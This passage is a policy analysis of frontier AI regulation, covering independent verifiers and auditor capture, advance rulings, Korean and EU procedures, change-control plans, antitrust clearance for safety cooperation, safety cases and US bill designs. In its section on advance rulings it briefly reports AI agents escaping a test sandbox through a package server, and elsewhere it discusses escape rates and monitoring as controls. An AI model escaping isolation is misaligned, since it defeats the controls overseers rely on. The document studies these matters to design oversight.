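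This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt their reports, and that a regulator can correct the problem. It does not show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them largely as a package. The comparison with frontier AI is also imperfect, because a lenient IVO would be much harder to catch than a lenient pollution auditor. Gujarat's inspectors could measure a chimney's emissions again and prove that an auditor's number was false, but no measurement can prove that an IVO should have put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

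Regulators can still look for signs of the same behaviour by checking whether an IVO's results cluster just above the passing mark, whether developers switch IVOs after a critical report, and whether some IVOs almost never find a deficiency. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the IVO market and its independence. That report would be much more useful if it included the results of these checks.

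### Delegated certification at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. On the Boeing 737 MAX, that work covered new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

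An IVO's staff should be under less pressure, since they would not work for the developer. The FAA's lack of knowledge is more relevant. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. An Under Secretary who relied on IVO reports for several years could similarly become unable to tell which reports to question.

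The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so one aircraft does not prove that delegation generally fails. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf. It also restricted delegation for critical design features until the FAA had checked the assumptions about how pilots would respond.

### Assignment, pooled payment and re-checks

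The remedies tested in Gujarat can partly replace one another, as another invented example shows. Suppose a client is worth $40 million in future profit to an IVO, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. An honest critical report then costs the IVO $20 million on average. The IVO's licence is worth $100 million, and it loses the licence if the government re-checks a lenient report and recognises it as lenient.

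If officials always detect leniency when they re-check a report, the government must re-check more than one report in five to make honesty more profitable than leniency. If they detect only half of the lenient reports they re-check, because the rest look like honest disagreement, the government must re-check more than two in five. If the government assigns the IVO for a fixed term, the IVO loses nothing by writing a critical report, and even occasional re-checks may be enough.

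Pooled payment does less on its own. Having developers pay into a common fund stops them from offering an IVO a higher fee or withholding payment, but if they still choose their IVOs, an IVO can lose a client by writing a critical report. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The proposal would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report, so outsiders could see which evaluators ever disagreed.

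ARI would route fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of revenue an IVO could take from any one developer, and require both IVOs and government teams to rotate. The revenue limit would be difficult to set in a small market. An IVO that worked for all four very large developers at equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 25% of its revenue from each.

Assigning IVOs to developers also has limits when there are so few companies. An IVO may still hope for other work from the developer, or its staff may hope for jobs there. It could also be assigned a developer whose systems it does not know well. Licensing IVOs separately for each type of risk, as ARI proposes, would help match them to developers.

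### ARI's three phases

ARI would introduce private verifiers only gradually. It thinks that no healthy market for them exists and that one may never develop.

| Phase | Who examines compliance in each area of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and an IVO that the developer chooses |
| Three | An IVO that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

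An area of risk would move to the next phase only after a named official had certified, against fixed criteria, that enough qualified IVOs existed. Oversight of cyber capability might therefore move years before oversight of loss of control. Even in the last phase, the government would conduct some examinations itself so that its staff could reproduce an IVO's work. A large difference between two examinations would trigger a review. This comparison is useful in a field that lacks measuring instruments, though both examiners could still share a mistaken assumption.

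ARI would give IVOs some protection from lawsuits while the government examined the same area, and reduce that protection as the IVOs' findings became more important. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would apply from the first licence, when IVOs would have the least experience and no government examiner would be working alongside them.

### Who should judge adequacy

These phases apply only to compliance. ARI says judgments of adequacy should be "never delegated". Compliance is a technical question that an examiner can answer by comparing conduct with a published standard. Adequacy is also a policy question, because a finding that a framework is too weak affects what the next standard will require of everyone. ARI adds that the government is more likely to run short of examiners than of expertise, which is a reason for it to hire outside help with routine examinations but make the final judgment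 itself.

King would let IVOs judge whether safeguards are adequate, and leave the Commerce Department to license them and deal with emergencies. He argues that private specialists can change their methods as models change, which a statute cannot do. IVOs could also recruit former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from public safety institutes. Competition and the threat of losing their licences would give IVOs reasons to do good work.

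King's point about changing methods is persuasive, but it doesn't require private judges, because a regulator with the power to revise its rules could also keep the detail out of the statute. His account of competition is weaker. He says no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Developers would therefore reward speed, competence and low prices, but not necessarily strictness. In Gujarat, competition for clients produced false reports.

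ARI's position depends on a government that can judge whether safeguards are adequate. CAISI's budget is small, and King wants Congress to fund it much better but sees its role as supplying methods of measurement. Government judgment doesn't guarantee clear duties either, because an official who rejects a framework without explaining why leaves the developer no better informed than a jury would. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration has been preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria".

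Congress could divide the job of setting the benchmark between officials and IVOs. IVOs may well be better than officials at answering technical questions, such as how likely agents are to escape from a sandbox. But a company selected by the developer has no authority to make the political choice of how much risk of mass death the public should accept in return for a model's benefits.

The regulator could set a maximum rate of escape from isolation under standard attacks and let IVOs compete over how to test for it, much as Hadfield and Clark intended. Nobody can yet measure alignment in that way, so an IVO could investigate the developer's evidence and give its opinion, but a public official would have to decide whether the evidence was enough and publish the reasons so that other developers could follow them.

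## Answering one developer's question in advance

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an IVO would judge a very large developer's safeguards only once they existed. A developer that wants an answer sooner could describe its plan to the regulator and ask whether the plan meets its duty. The reply is called a prospective ruling, and tax, securities and competition authorities have given them for decades. The AI laws of South Korea and the European Union let companies ask a narrower question, whether a system or model belongs in a regulated category.

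A ruling could help an engineer designing a sandbox more than any general document would. The developer could send the regulator a plan of the sandbox, including its credentials and monitors, and ask whether the design provides "adequate isolation" for one named series of evaluations.

### Four forms of answer

Terms differ between authorities. These are the usual ones, with an example of each form.

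| Form | Who may ask | Facts to disclose | Whom the answer binds | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion, such as those of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone proposing a course of action | The question, the law concerned, all material facts and the names of those involved | The FTC, which will not act against a requester that relied on the opinion in good faith. Advice from its staff does not bind it | When the FTC rescinds it. The requester must then stop promptly |
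| No-action letter, such as those of Securities and Exchange Commission staff | A company planning a particular product or transaction | A full description of the plan | Nobody, strictly. Staff state that they would not recommend enforcement | When the facts differ from the letter, or staff withdraw it |
| Declaratory order, under the US Administrative Procedure Act | Anyone facing a legal uncertainty that the agency agrees to resolve | Enough for the agency to make formal findings | The agency and the parties, like its other orders | When the agency lawfully changes it or a court overturns it |
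| Confirmation of status, as in South Korea | The company offering the system | A summary of the product and its training data | The authority, on whether the category applies | Usually when the system or its use changes materially |

A declaratory order gives the developer the most protection, but it also takes the agency the most work, because a court can review the findings. Officials can write a no-action letter faster, since it only states what they themselves intend to do. In either case, a hospital could still sue the developer if the developer's AI agents wrecked the hospital's computers.

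### Facts the developer did not know

Suppose OpenAI had asked for a ruling on its sandbox in June 2026. It had tested the sandbox and believed that its agents could not reach the internet, so it would probably have told the regulator that. The regulator might well have approved. The agents then got out through the package server.

A ruling normally covers only the facts in the request, so OpenAI would have lost its protection because of an honest mistake. A regulator could instead protect any developer that described its sandbox honestly and tested it as promised. Developers would gain more certainty, but they would face no penalty for a flaw nobody had noticed. Either way, the regulator should ask how the developer checked each important fact, and require the developer to report at once if any of those facts turns out to be false.

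Officials may be ruling on incomplete facts if their rulings repeat developers' descriptions without mentioning any test, or if incidents keep involving components that developers left out of their requests.

### South Korea's confirmation procedure

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and many of its duties apply to "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines this as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The ten areas include energy, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, and decisions such as hiring and lending. The government can add others by decree.

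Before offering a system, a company must assess whether the system is high-impact. If the company is still unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. Large foreign companies make the request through a local representative, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024).

*'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) includes a Korean lawyer's account of how to apply. The company applies online with a summary of its product and an overview of its training data. The ministry wants it to finish its own assessment first. Under the ministry's guidelines, a system must be used in a listed area and have a serious enough effect to qualify as high-impact, and the seriousness depends partly on how much a person really controls the outcome. Software that ranks job applicants might qualify even if a manager signs off every ranking, but software that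 corrects spelling in their applications would not.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave officials 30 days to answer, with one extension of 30 days if they explained it in writing. A company would therefore have to allow about two months before a launch.

Companies have good reason to ask, because public accounts conflict on what counts as high-impact. KBS World's *ICT Ministry Pledges to Implement AI Framework Act*, published the day before the law took effect, described only vehicles with Level 4 automation or above as high-impact in practice. The lawyer's August column treats the category as much wider.

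The ministry does not appear to have published the number of formal confirmation requests. It has released figures for its free help desk, which gives advice but does not decide a system's status. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 117 of them about high-impact status.

Enquiries fell quickly after the launch. The desk received 552 by phone and online in ten weeks, but the weekly number dropped from 132 to 44, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 지원데스크, 주간 상담 3분의 1로 '뚝'* (2026). The ministry took this as a sign that companies understood the law better. Companies may also have felt less urgency because nobody was about to fine them.

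ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 지원데스크 가동…업계 "지속성 보장 필요"* (2026) describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will in principle neither investigate nor impose fines. Exceptions include fatal accidents and serious human rights violations. The duties have applied since January. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 기본법 지원데스크, 스타트업 '법적 불확실성' 걷어낸다*, the help desk was due to run until the end of 2026. Unless the ministry extends it, free advice could end just before fines become possible.

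Some companies may never ask. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports lawyer Kang Ji-won's warning about banks that build their own AI to screen borrowers. Such a bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so the Act's duties on AI businesses do not apply to it. Kang wants the law to rule out that reading.

### What the procedure leaves out for very large models

The Korean Act also has duties for very large models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. Shin & Kim explain that developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks at each stage of a model's life, run a system for managing those risks, and send the results to the minister. The ministry's draft set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as SB 53. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says that, to be covered, a model must also use cutting-edge technology and be risky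 enough to significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

The confirmation procedure covers only high-impact status. A frontier developer cannot use it to find out whether its risk management or sandbox is good enough.

The penalties give such a developer little reason to ask anyway. Fines can reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Shin & Kim list three grounds for them: failing to tell users that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order after an investigation. A developer that neglected its safety duties would apparently face no fine until it disobeyed an order to comply.

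### Contesting systemic-risk status in the EU

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider attach arguments that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the safety duties apply.

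A provider can raise the question before training ends. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that developers plan these training runs and allocate the computing power well ahead. But evidence about a model's characteristics is hard to produce before the model exists. Test results from a finished model give the developer a much better case, though by then the release may be only weeks away.

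Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. A cautious provider would therefore prepare to comply in full, which removes much of the benefit of asking.

When the Commission itself has designated a model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the provider could request a reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission refused on 1 November, the provider could ask again from 1 May. Article 52 gives this right to providers of designated models and does not mention providers whose first arguments failed.

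The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. It does not appear to have published how many providers have notified it of a model or contested a classification, so there is no public evidence of how persuasive an argument against classification has to be.

### Why companies rarely ask

Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, gave a strategic explanation for why US taxpayers seldom request advance rulings, although tax law is uncertain and a ruling would settle their position. A request draws attention to a doubtful item and puts it before specialists, who are more likely than an auditor to find the problem. Without a request, the taxpayer may never be audited, or the auditor may miss the item.

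In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is an even chance that its sandbox is inadequate. The regulator examines one developer in five. If it examines this developer's sandbox and finds it inadequate, the developer must pay a $50 million fine and spend $12 million on better isolation.

- If the developer stays quiet, its expected cost is 6.2, which is a tenth of 62.
- If it asks, it has an even chance of having to spend 12, and preparing the request costs 2. Its expected cost is 8.

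The developer stays quiet, and an inadequate sandbox may remain in use. Asking costs less than staying quiet only when the chance of examination is above about 26%. During a grace period with no investigations or fines, staying quiet costs the developer nothing, so few requests are likely.

There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could examine all of them every year, and Givati's explanation would then mostly not apply. Developers would still have another reason not to submit a request, because if it discussed a package server's weaknesses, a claimant could use it as evidence.

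Companies will ask regulators for answers in advance if the terms are better, as they have in health care. The inspector general of the US health department has issued several hundred advisory opinions since 1997 on whether business arrangements break the federal ban on kickbacks. Violations carry severe penalties, each opinion binds the department, and officials normally have 60 days to issue one.

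A regulator that receives few requests should find out why before concluding that its rules are clear. If inspectors keep finding breaches on points that nobody asked about, companies are probably choosing not to ask.

### What happened when everyone asked

European competition law had the opposite problem. Under a 1962 regulation, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement between them and ask it to exempt the agreement from the general ban on restricting competition. Only the Commission could grant an individual exemption. Notifying it also protected companies from fines for what they did under the agreement while they waited for a decision.

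Companies notified the Commission of almost everything, and some 37,000 cases had accumulated by 1967. The Commission could take only a small number of formal decisions a year, so it closed most files with "comfort letters", short administrative letters that did not bind national courts. It also wrote block exemptions, which cleared whole classes of ordinary agreements.

The Commission learned little about serious breaches from notifications, since members of a secret cartel have no reason to report it. In a 1999 white paper on reforming the system, the Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that banned a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. The EU abolished notification from 1 May 2004, and companies now assess their own agreements. The Commission kept a power to declare in the public interest that an agreement is lawful, but appears never to have used it.

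Frontier developers are too few to produce 37,000 requests, but they change their models often. If ten developers each asked about an update every two weeks, the regulator would receive 260 requests a year. Five teams that each needed a month per request could answer 60. A regulator that protects developers while their requests are pending therefore needs to limit what they can ask about and turn repeated answers into general rules.

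### Letters for one company

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a policy on no-action letters in 2016 and issued one letter in the next three years. The letter went to Upstart in 2017. Upstart is an online lender whose machine-learning model used information such as education and work history to judge borrowers, and it worried that this might breach the law against discrimination in lending. In return for the letter, Upstart agreed to send the bureau data on its lending.

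In 2019 the bureau published some evidence from that exchange, a comparison based on Upstart's results. In it, the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. The bureau then made its policy more generous and issued several more letters, including a second one to Upstart in 2020.

In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the bureau needed time to review them. The letter was meant to support innovation, but keeping it would have delayed the changes, so Upstart asked to end it early and the bureau agreed. Frontier models change more often than lending models, so a regulator should treat early terminations and long lists of requested amendments as signs that its rulings are too narrow.

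The bureau ended the policy in September 2022. It complained that some companies had publicly claimed benefits that it had not given them.

Letters like these can also create special rules for the companies that ask. Upstart's competitors had no letter, even if they used similar models, and a small company may not be able to afford lawyers to prepare a request. A regulator can detect the problem by counting how many of its rulings go to the same few developers and checking whether it treats others in the same situation the same way.

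Publishing answers is the simplest remedy. The bureau's revised policy also let trade associations apply for a template for their members to use, and the Bank Policy Institute obtained one for small loans in 2020. In March 2026, South Korea's ministry published a casebook based on questions to its help desk, with the reasoning behind each answer. Small companies and startups made up 36.2% of those who asked online, and large companies 32.7%, so the free service did not mainly benefit large companies.

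An AI regulator could publish the reasons for a ruling on a sandbox and keep the network diagram secret. It could also let any developer with materially the same arrangement rely on the ruling.

### Advice services and regulatory sandboxes

Four UK regulators, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, ran a joint AI and Digital Hub as a one-year pilot from April 2024, with £2 million from the government. A company could ask the hub about a new product if the question concerned at least two of the regulators. The hub gave free, informal answers that did not bind the regulators, and it published anonymised case studies.

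When one product falls under several laws, a joint answer prevents a company from getting four incompatible replies. But if the answer is informal, the company bears the risk that a regulator will change its mind. None of the four regulators is responsible for catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the hub could not have told a developer how much isolation to build.

A regulatory sandbox goes further and lets a company try a product under supervision with some relief from the usual penalties. (This is unrelated to the isolated computers in which developers test agents.) Utah created one in 2024. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, which may reduce fines or give the company time to correct a breach before the state penalises it. The original law limited agreements to 12 months, with one extension. An applicant must show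 that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and that it will monitor the results.

Utah has signed only a few agreements. The first was with ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers. Another, announced in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI system renew certain prescriptions. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act alone. This gives the state early evidence while a doctor can still catch mistakes.

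The same design would work badly for a frontier model's rarest dangers. Supervising 250 prescriptions can reveal a common error, but 250 test runs without incident reveal little about an escape that happens once in 10,000 runs.

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes too. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. This division makes sense for frontier AI because the people an experiment might harm have not agreed to take part.

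### Approving a range of changes at once

Upstart's difficulty was that each change to its model could require a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

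A plan for an AI-enabled device has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results each version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, a company that makes software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. It could do so if the new version reached the promised accuracy, but it could not start using the software to look for tumours, because the FDA expects changes to stay within the device's intended use.

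A similar plan could cover a frontier model's post-training updates. Post-training is training after the main run that shapes how a model behaves and what tasks it can do. The plan below is illustrative, with invented numbers, and no regulator appears to have approved one like it.

For six months, the developer may fine-tune the model and train it further by reinforcement learning, using up to 2% of the original training compute in total. It may not weaken the model's safeguards, give it new kinds of access to outside systems or start from a new main training run.

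Under the protocol, the developer tests every update in an approved sandbox, using a fixed amount of effort to draw out the model's abilities. The update may go ahead only if the model solves no more than 20% of a secret set of difficult hacking tasks and still refuses at least 98% of a set of harmful requests. An outside tester repeats the tests on one update in four, chosen at random.

In its assessment, the developer explains how several updates might interact and compares each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version the regulator approved.

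That comparison matters because small steps add up.

| Version | Hacking tasks solved | Rise since the previous version | Rise since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 12% | | |
| Update 1 | 15% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 2 | 18% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Update 3 | 21% | 3 points | 9 points |

If the plan only limited each update to a rise of 4 points, all three updates would pass, and so would every later update of the same size. The overall limit of 20% stops the third update.

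Test scores are also imprecise. With 200 tasks, a score of 18% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the second update might already be over the limit. A strict plan would require the whole range to fall below 20%, and only the first update would pass, narrowly. With 2,000 tasks, the margin at 18% shrinks to about 1.7 points, and the second update would pass as well. The regulator would have to decide whether the added precision justified writing 1,800 more tasks.

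The comparison with medicine is weakest on purpose and measurement. A stroke detector has one intended use, and doctors can check whether it found the stroke, whereas a frontier model has many uses, and an update could give it a dangerous ability that none of the agreed tests covers. Even without an update, researchers could discover a better way of prompting the approved model that raises its score from 12% to 25%. The regulator would then have approved a more dangerous model than it thought.

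The plan therefore needs conditions that end it early. A serious incident should suspend it, as should an unexpected ability or a new testing method that raises the approved model's score above the limit. The developer would have to report any of these within a fixed time and stop issuing updates under the plan until the regulator replies. An authority that reviews models before release could approve such a plan together with the model.

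Someone would also have to settle who is responsible when an approved update goes wrong. At the November seminar that 김 reports, Jeong Jun-hwa of South Korea's National Assembly Research Service said lawmakers should consider how to divide responsibility when a model works properly on delivery but becomes defective after further training or an update. A change plan would at least record what the developer changed and which tests it ran.

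### Antitrust clearance for cooperation on safety

Developers may also want to know whether they can cooperate, for example by sharing details of escapes from test environments, adopting common isolation measures, or agreeing to delay a kind of model until they know how to control it. Competition law generally bans agreements that restrict competition, and claimants in the US can recover three times their loss.

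In the United States, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct. They have to describe the plan in full before they carry it out. The FTC's advisory opinions can serve the same purpose. Neither binds private claimants, and a US letter would not bind the European Commission.

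No AI developer's request for clearance to coordinate on safety or pace appears to have become public in 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody asked, because the Justice Department normally doesn't publish a request until it answers. Companies already share some safety information without a published letter from the department. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

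The developers' chance of clearance depends on what they want to do. In 2014 the Justice Department cleared TruSTAR, a platform on which companies would share information about cyberattacks, because it was satisfied that they would not exchange competitively sensitive information such as prices. Sharing the technical details of an agent's escape is very similar. The authorities can also act fast. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

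Common standards are a little riskier, because large companies could choose measures that their smaller rivals cannot afford. US law partly protects joint research and standard-setting. Participants that notify the authorities are liable only for actual damages, and a court has to weigh the benefits of their cooperation before finding it illegal.

An agreement on pace would be much harder to clear. If competitors agree to delay their products, a court may treat that as a restriction of output, whatever their reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

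Each developer can still slow down alone, and all of them can obey a government order to do so. They could also coordinate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. For an agreement on the pace of AI development, officials would first have to find that it was necessary for national defence. They would also have to supervise the companies' meetings, so the government would share responsibility for how fast the companies went.

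## Reviewing each model before release

A prospective ruling is based on a developer's description of its plans, but in a release review, officials or outside experts test the finished model and tell the developer whether it is safe enough to offer to the public. A statute can then use a term as loose as "adequate safeguards", because the reviewer decides what it requires for each model.

A review usually runs in four stages:

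1. The developer hands over the model, its own test results and an account of its safeguards.
2. The reviewer looks for gaps in that evidence and runs its own tests.
3. The reviewer compares the results with its criteria, then approves the model, refuses it or sets conditions.
4. After release, the developer reports incidents and resubmits any version that differs substantially.

The answer holds for one model with one set of safeguards. Other developers learn from it only if the reviewer publishes its reasons.

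The law also has to specify whether a release can go ahead if the reviewer misses its deadline, and US drug law has tried it both ways. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the evidence incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. She was still asking for more when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that no new drug could be sold until the agency had approved it.

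Automatic permission after a deadline protects developers from a slow regulator. It is much safer if the reviewer can restart the review period when evidence is missing, as Kelsey did.

### Safety cases

A developer can present its evidence as a safety case. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk of a major cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s.

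*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make that a model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make the inability argument for hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could contribute to serious harm, designs test tasks that stand in for each one, and shows that the model fails them.

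That argument is no longer available once the model passes. Suppose a new model, with its safeguards off, breaks into a simulated hospital network in 30% of attempts. Its developer has to rely on the safeguards instead, and makes these (invented) estimates for the first year after release:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals will make about 200 serious attempts to use the model for an attack | Records of misuse of earlier models | 200 attempts |
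| The safeguards stop 95% of them | Attacks by hired testers | 10 attempts |
| Monitoring stops nine in ten of the rest before any damage | Trials with staged attacks | 1 successful attack |
| A successful attack has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs about $5 billion | Past cyberattacks and expert judgement | A chance of about **2%** |

If someone publishes a way around the safeguards, and the safeguards then stop only 80% of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to four and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8%. The reviewer should therefore spend more time attacking the safeguards than repeating the hospital test. It should also question whether the safeguards and the monitoring fail independently, since someone clever enough to get past one may well get past the other.

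The developer cannot use a safety case to establish what risk is "unacceptable". If the regulator has set a limit of 1% a year, this model fails. If it has set none, the developer and the reviewer can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to release the model.

People can also treat a safety case as a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A reviewer should be suspicious of a developer whose safety case contains no evidence against its main claim.

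### Approval before training and before release

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) set out a full approval scheme for the largest AI projects, citing the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as precedents. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards.

The paper names five difficulties:

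- a developer might deploy a model without permission;
- the regulator has to specify what makes a model ready for deployment;
- experiments on the model have to give reliable results;
- the regulator needs a way to let safe models skip the process;
- the process has to avoid needless cost and delay.

The EU's code of practice left developers to specify readiness when it let them choose their own risk tiers. Reliable experiments may be getting harder to run. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that as models become more powerful, it is harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do.

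When a developer asks for permission to train a model, there is no model to test, so the reviewer can examine only plans, security and staff. It can't say much about how dangerous the model will be, but it could already settle how the developer must isolate agents during later tests.

### Four federal designs

None of the main US proposals of 2026 has become law, and two of them have no published text.

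OpenAI's 2 June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. Citing unnamed aides and a lobbyist, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe releases. The senators do not appear to have introduced it. In November, Cruz was still hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

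The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, includes no review before release, but it would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to stop a model. Trahan's November revision may change those powers. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill, which Baker Botts still described in November as an early, private draft.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Senate draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft |
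|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | CAISI assesses capabilities, safeguards and the resulting risk; there is no pass mark | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks; no published test for an unsafe model | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries |
| **Deadline** | A limit in the statute; if CAISI is late, the developer may release | Not published | None for a review; orders last 45 or 90 days | None reported for the court; evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
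| **Power to block** | None | Release | Development, deployment and internal use | Release or use |
| **Who decides** | The developer | The government; the details are unsettled | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **Appeal** | Nothing to appeal | Federal court | An expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | Not reported |

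Under OpenAI's proposal, the duty would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but the blueprint doesn't specify who would decide when that is. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to finish in time, which would defeat much of the purpose of a compulsory evaluation whenever CAISI was overworked. A developer could also use up part of the evaluation period by being slow to provide access. A statute could prevent this by starting the period only when CAISI has a working copy of the model and all the evidence it requires.

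The senators disagree about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing.

### A serious risk that is not imminent

The developer of the model with the 2% annual chance of a $5 billion catastrophe could build stronger safeguards in two months, which would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm over a year would fall from $100 million to $25 million. If the delay costs the developer and its customers $40 million, waiting is worthwhile for society. The developer may still prefer to release now, because it bears much of the cost of waiting and might never pay for the harm.

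**OpenAI's blueprint could not stop the release.** CAISI would probably discover the weakness and recommend the stronger safeguards, but the developer could publish that advice and release the model anyway. Ignoring public advice from a government laboratory would look bad to customers, and worse to a jury if the catastrophe happened. Before the review, the developer would know which subjects CAISI tests, how long CAISI has and that the final decision is its own, but not which safeguards CAISI would ask for.

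**The Senate draft might stop it.** Rozen says the power to block would not require a risk to be imminent. But it is unclear whether the bill would cover hacking. Cruz said it addresses "biological or nuclear threats", while Cantwell wants the tests to include cyberattacks. The developer would also know very little beforehand, because a duty of care is an open standard. The senators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A safety case would be a natural form for that proof. If the Secretary published what a safety case must contain and how much risk may remain, the developer could check its own model before submitting it.

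**Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the developer could release the model depends on the meaning of "imminent."** The bill defines the word loosely, and a literal reading might cover a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss. Under the word's ordinary meaning, the developer could release the model once it had published the required report.

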